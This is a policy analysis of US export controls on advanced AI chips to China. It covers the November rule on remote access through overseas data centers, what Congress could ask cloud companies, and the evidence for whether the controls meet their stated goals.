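Under a new rule that took effect on November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a license, even if the chips stay where they are.

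The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s or about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 760 H200s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about 153 days, so a developer willing to wait could still train a capable model without exceeding the threshold.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. A Chinese company might therefore stay under it by renting 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could use all five sites to answer users' questions. Each site's operator might not know about the other four contracts.

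BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shopper sees. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption would need a way to tell what its customer is running, and a committee would need to know how the operator does this.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Figures from before that date will be of little use for measuring the rule's full effect. The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries that BIS considers a high diversion risk depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Those reports are a longer-lasting source of data.

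The best public evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips comes from people familiar with their plans. According to The Business Times, they told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but one person said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

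The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's estimate that the gap would double assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule doesn't impose. The estimate also doesn't imply that half of Moonshot's computing is abroad, because some of its computers may be busy serving customers and a release depends on research as well as training time. Z.AI's model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Still, the reports make it likely that renting has been a substantial substitute for at least one leading developer.

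Rental prices are a rough check, because a loss of Chinese demand would lower them but so would new supply. The Business Times puts the index price of renting one Nvidia B300 chip at $7.72 an hour at the end of October; it later fell 7 percent to $7.19. Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Nvidia had also begun to limit rentals to Chinese customers before the rule, so a later decline in those rentals might not be due to BIS alone. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

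### What to ask cloud companies

A customer list wouldn't be enough, because a Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. For each large customer, a committee would need:

- the ultimate parent company, and any reseller between the cloud company and the user
- the chip models and quantities, the data center's address, and the contract's start and end dates
- the chip-hours the customer reserved and the chip-hours it used
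- whether the site shares work with others, and the total computing it provides to Chinese companies
- the basis for any claim that the work is a recommender system

Chip-hours matter because they include how long a customer uses the chips, which a chip count leaves out. A customer that uses 1,000 H200s for a year gets 8.76 million chip-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3, while a customer that rents the same number for a week gets 168,000.

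Much of this information should already exist, because the November rule requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. BIS already requires a list of remote users for H200 sales to China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, and a committee could also ask cloud companies for a similar list.

Cloud companies have reasonable objections. Their contracts usually promise confidentiality, and detailed usage logs could reveal when a customer is preparing a new product. Customers' files may contain medical records or private messages. The U.S. Stored Communications Act limits what companies that offer computing to the public may give the government, and lawyers could dispute how it applies to a congressional committee. Privacy laws in their home countries may also forbid foreign operators to answer.

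Most of these concerns apply to what customers store and run. A committee can use company names, chip counts and hours to estimate how much computing customers rent, without seeing their data or workloads. As with license files, it could read the names in private and publish only totals. The recommender exemption is harder to check this way, but an outside auditor could examine a sample of those customers and report only whether the claim was true.

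Jurisdiction is a more serious obstacle. Congress can subpoena Amazon or Microsoft, but a Malaysian operator with no American business could ignore a subpoena. Congress can get around this through license applications under the new rule. An operator that wants to keep its large Chinese customers has to apply to BIS, and the chairman or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction can then request the file under section 1761(h). Operators below the threshold, or with exempt customers, won't have to apply.

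That route depends on the rule surviving. Opponents could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and to the House's vote of 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act, reported in Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. They could argue that the House would not have passed a bill to close the loophole if BIS already had power over cloud rentals. BIS can answer that it is licensing the chips and their use, as it has long done, not the rental itself. China has objected on other grounds. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The ministry could also tell Chinese customers not to cooperate with the ownership checks.

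A committee that wants to know why the threshold is 12 million will also have to look beyond Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, so the analysis behind the number may be in their files.

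## Evidence on whether the restrictions achieve their goals

Even a complete record of the chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle and rent would not show whether the restrictions work, because officials have given several reasons for the restrictions and the same shipment can undermine one goal while advancing another.

### The stated goals

The military goal has the firmest legal basis. Under ECRA, the government controls exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted this passage in a July letter to Lutnick. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) likewise describes the chip rules as a way to keep advanced technology from foreign militaries.

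Officials have also wanted to slow Chinese AI more generally. According to the Democrats' letter, the administration said it restricted the H20 in April 2025 because the chip was helping Beijing develop AI that harmed US national security. Others talk about keeping the United States ahead. Tim Scott said at the Senate Banking Committee's December 3 hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

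Supporters of licensed sales add a fourth goal, keeping China reliant on American technology. Jensen Huang argued in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

Two cabinet members have described another use for the controls, in trade negotiations. In July 2025 Lutnick said the government had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip". A month earlier, Kessler had testified that BIS bases controls on national security and foreign policy. If the H20 rule was partly a bargaining tool, lifting it in exchange for magnets could count as a success even if the chips then strengthened Chinese AI.

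Whether the same sales count as a success or a failure therefore depends on the goal of the restrictions. Nvidia's reported Chinese sales for the October 2026 quarter would cover about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these chips would add about 4 percent. That would slightly set back the goal of slowing Chinese AI while slightly helping to keep China reliant on Nvidia. It would barely affect the US lead, since 80,000 chips are about 0.4 percent of the world total. The military effect depends on who uses the chips, since a military laboratory might need only 1,000.

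| Goal | Indicator | Data needed | Result that would count against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to China's military | Restricted chips that military users own or rent | Procurement records, serial numbers, cloud contracts, intelligence reports | Military users can regularly get as many as they need |
| Slow China's frontier AI | Computing power available to Chinese developers, and delays to their models | Chip counts by model, rental hours, training dates | Developers have about as much as they would have had without the rules |
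| Preserve a US lead | Each country's share of computing power; the gap between their best models | Sales and customs records; tests that developers haven't seen | China catches up on both, and the controls helped it do so |
| Keep China reliant on US technology | Share of Chinese AI work that runs on American chips | Usage by chip type, including rented chips | Chinese buyers switch permanently because of the rules |

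The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report within 360 days on every chip control aimed at China. For each control, the bureau would state the original goal, describe the effect on China's military and AI computing capacity, and judge whether the control works. It would also report whether any revenue that American companies lost went to allies or to Chinese competitors. The bill calls for numbers wherever practicable but doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without the control.

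### What if imports fell by half?

That missing estimate is the counterfactual, and a simple example shows why it matters. Suppose China imports 1 million AI chips in the year before a new rule and 500,000 in the year after. The rule may have caused the drop, but there are at least three other explanations:

- **Early buying.** Chinese companies wanted 750,000 chips in each year but expected a rule, so they bought 250,000 of the second year's chips early. Over the two years they got everything they wanted.
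- **Beijing's policy.** The Chinese government told companies to stop ordering American chips, as it reportedly did with the H200.
- **A shortage.** Factories couldn't meet worldwide demand, and American buyers paid more.

The drop could also understate the rule's effect. If Chinese companies would have bought 2 million chips in the second year without the rule, it reduced their imports by 75 percent.

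GAO reports that BIS put its chip rules into effect before the public could comment, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling chips beforehand. But buyers could still guess that more rules were coming, especially after the first ones.

Economists often handle the counterfactual problem with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that a policy affects and subtract the change in a similar group that it doesn't. If imports of restricted chips fell 50 percent while imports of comparable unrestricted chips fell 20 percent, the estimated effect of the policy would be a drop of 30 percentage points. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. That condition is hard to meet for AI chips because the rules cover all the leading models and every buyer in China, which leaves no good comparison group.

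### Studies of trade and of listed companies

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper for the European Commission's research service, compares products that US controls affected with products that they didn't. It uses data on monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. The data include 32 product codes for chips, chipmaking equipment and materials, and the paper studies four rounds of controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

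The controls reduced US chip exports to China by an estimated 21 percent. They had no statistically significant effect on US equipment exports, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. EU exports rose 139 percent and Japanese exports 65 percent. The increase became visible after about eight months and lasted. This fits the House Select Committee's finding that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted Chinese buyers while American companies sold less.

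Congress can't learn much about AI chips from the 21 percent figure, because the chips share customs codes with many other products and mostly ship from Taiwan. Taiwan's exports of chips and equipment to China are more relevant, and they fell after the controls, but those totals are just as broad.

The equipment result has a different weakness. Bonnet and colleagues' statistical controls account for general changes in trade between two countries and in an exporter's ability to supply a product, but not for a surge in Chinese demand for chipmaking machines in particular. China was subsidizing new chip factories at the time, so some of the 66 percent might have happened anyway.

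*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), by researchers at the nonprofit research organization MITRE, compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with unlisted companies in the same industries, using financial data from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a sign of whether a company can survive, so the paper concludes that listed companies generally shrink but stay in business.

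Those are large effects, but the 149 companies are only 12 percent of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, because the rest lacked enough data. Each company also needed at least three years of data after its listing, so the sample excludes any that closed sooner and makes survival look more common than it was. A company that moves its business to a new, unlisted affiliate would also seem to have shrunk. Albertson and colleagues couldn't observe such moves, but Huawei's links to SwaySure and Pengxinxu suggest that they matter.

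Listed companies that shrink now may not fall behind later. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed companies increased their research spending or filed more patents. One found that a 2007 US rule raised affected Chinese companies' research spending by roughly 50 percent. If the AI chip rules have a similar effect, they could slow Chinese AI for several years and still make China less reliant on American technology.

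Studies that only compare activity before and after a rule may also mistake the effects of other events for effects of the rule. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often developers copied open-source software projects in the weeks around four US policy dates, including October 7, 2022. It separates language-model projects from others, which helps, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after that date, so interest in language models would have jumped even without a chip rule.

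*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates the gap between the best chip Nvidia makes and the best it may export, which requires no comparison group. It found that the 2025 limits capped exports at a performance level that chips had passed in 2020, and that a later relaxation raised the cap to a level passed in 2024. The estimate assumes that nobody breaks the rules and that no company outside US control sells a comparable chip, so it measures how strict the rules are as written, not how much they hold China back.

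### What the Government Accountability Office reviewed

Senators asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 chip rule and report by December 1, 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. The report GAO published on December 2 mostly describes how Commerce wrote the rules, worked with six other agencies, and responded when companies had trouble complying. This information doesn't show how effective the rules were, since even well-run rules can have little effect on China's computing power.

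GAO's *Export Controls*, another review published in June 2025, recommended better workforce planning and information sharing at Commerce. Neither change would show Congress what the controls had achieved. GAO's auditors have access to license files, so they could, for example, choose a group of refused applications and try to find out whether each Chinese buyer then bought a permitted chip, found another seller, rented chips, or went without.

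### China's share of computing power

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power come closest to measuring the second and third goals. In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's total. His source was Epoch AI's research on large computing clusters. The dataset behind that research, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), includes only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing power. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) reports that Epoch AI estimates China's share at roughly 15 percent.

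The dataset's low coverage would distort the comparison if it missed a larger proportion of computing power in one country than in the other. For example, if it included 30 percent of American computing power and 10 percent of Chinese, a recorded American lead of five to one would be a true lead of less than two to one.

Epoch AI has since produced two estimates that don't depend on finding individual clusters. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated chip sales among the companies that bought them. The later estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs data.

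| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters, 2025 | Clusters that researchers could identify | About 75% | About 15% |
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled or rented ones | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Chip imports, October 2026 | Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

The last two estimates differ less than they appear to. The owners estimate implies that Chinese companies lawfully had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises China's share to about 8 percent. Chinese figures give some independent support for the lawful total. Tao reports that the research firm IDC expected China to reach 1,037 quintillion 16-bit operations per second by the end of 2025, equal to the capacity of about 1.05 million H100s.

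The United States has a large lead, and Epoch AI found that China's share of ownership had fallen over time. The controls probably contributed, but American spending is an obvious alternative explanation. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. China's share would have fallen during such a boom even if its companies could buy any chip they wanted. But Chinese investment might be higher if more chips were available, and the private total leaves out government money.

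Unmet demand would be better evidence. Sellers applied to export 3.44 million H200s and MI325Xs to China in about six months. If those applications reflected real orders, the chips would have increased China's stock of 2 million H100-equivalents by at least 170 percent. The applications probably overstate demand, but even the 879,868 chips that BIS approved would have increased the stock by more than 40 percent, so the earlier restrictions probably made some difference.

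### Are Chinese models a fair test?

Members of Congress often judge the controls by how good Chinese AI models are. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score an American model had reached 93 days earlier.

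The gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. American companies may also have reached that score privately before releasing anything.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to 10 on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more reliable. Stanford's AI Index puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7 percent.

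In Raschka's comparison, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford and also designs its own, so something other than export controls must explain much of the difference between Ergo and Kimi. This makes it harder to treat a model's lag behind the closed models as a measure of its developer's access to chips.

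Better methods are one possible explanation for Chinese developers' progress under the restrictions. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot have found ways for a model to process long documents with less computation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also credits China's open approach with keeping its developers close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power.

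The measured gaps in AI performance between the United States and China are mostly under a year, less than a rough calculation based on computing power would suggest. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year, and every developer learned them at once, a company with a third of the leader's computing power would be one year behind, and one with a tenth would be about two years behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

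Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could partly explain why the gap is short. It helps a developer follow the leader closely but is much less useful for getting ahead. The gap could therefore be short despite a serious shortage of chips, and better protection against distillation could widen it without any change in the export rules.

The export rules in force when a Chinese model is released may have had little effect on it. Chinese developers can still use the H800s and H20s they bought before BIS restricted them. New chips take time to install, and then the developer has to train, test and release a model. If all that takes a year, a rule from late 2025 would first affect models released in late 2026. Nvidia began delivering H200s to China only in mid-2026, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably weak evidence of the effect of allowing those sales. Smuggled and rented chips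 add to the uncertainty.

Computing power also affects more than how good a country's best model is. A company short of chips may release a strong model but be unable to serve many customers, or take longer to produce the next one. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A chip shortage could explain that gap, but so could lower prices and weaker demand, so waiting lists, limits on use, and delayed releases would be better evidence for a committee to look for. Moonshot, for example, reportedly expected that losing overseas chips would double the time between its major models.

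### The evidence behind each position

Lawmakers who want tighter rules can cite Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, who said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese chips aren't close to filling that gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

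This supports the view that the controls slow Chinese AI. It is weaker evidence that they limit military use, the goal Elizabeth Warren emphasized at the December hearing. If a rule kept out 99 percent of a million chips, the remaining 10,000 could still be enough for several military projects.

Lawmakers also draw different conclusions from smuggling. Scott treats it as proof that American security "is still being jeopardized". In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China called the controls "highly effective" and cited DeepSeek's reported reliance on smuggled chips as a sign of Chinese weakness. Both can be right, since people smuggle goods that are scarce. The price of smuggled chips would help show how scarce they are. A price three times the American one would mean that buyers are short of alternatives, while a 10 percent markup would mean that the controls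 raise their costs only slightly.

Nvidia argues that restrictions give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The best evidence for this is that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new computing power in China. Epoch AI attributes the change to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the government tightened the H20 rules. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, however, and Huawei's may do worse in practice. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concluded that the controls were "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent push for self-reliance.

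But customers who buy Huawei's chips because they can't get Nvidia's may not have switched for good. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years, largely because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

Nvidia's supporters also cite the cost to American companies. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, estimated that a complete break with China would cost US chipmakers about $77 billion in sales in the first year. That is a much more drastic policy than the current rules. In the same model, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gain $62 billion. So at least at first, most of the lost business would go to companies in friendly countries rather than to Huawei.

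Whether export controls are worth such a cost depends on both the evidence and how much weight a government gives to national security. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, which uses an economic model of rivalry between the two countries, found no reason for the controls when it counted only what people consume.

The two sides are now closer on enforcement. Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), and he testified that no company could stop them on its own.

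Officials who favor licensed sales argue that refusing licenses achieves little if China has alternatives. Bessent said in July 2025 that Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip" to the H20, and White House officials relied on a similar assessment of Huawei before Trump allowed H200 sales. They can fairly point out that Chinese models are only months behind after four years of restrictions. The sales so far are also small compared with the American total, and licensed chips leave records that smuggled ones don't.

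The assessment of Huawei is the weak point, because if Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, most Chinese demand would go unmet. H200 sales would then mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Chinese chips. Commerce could address this by estimating how many Huawei chips each licensed H200 would displace. If the number is close to zero, the sales speed up China's AI considerably without doing much to keep the country reliant on Nvidia.
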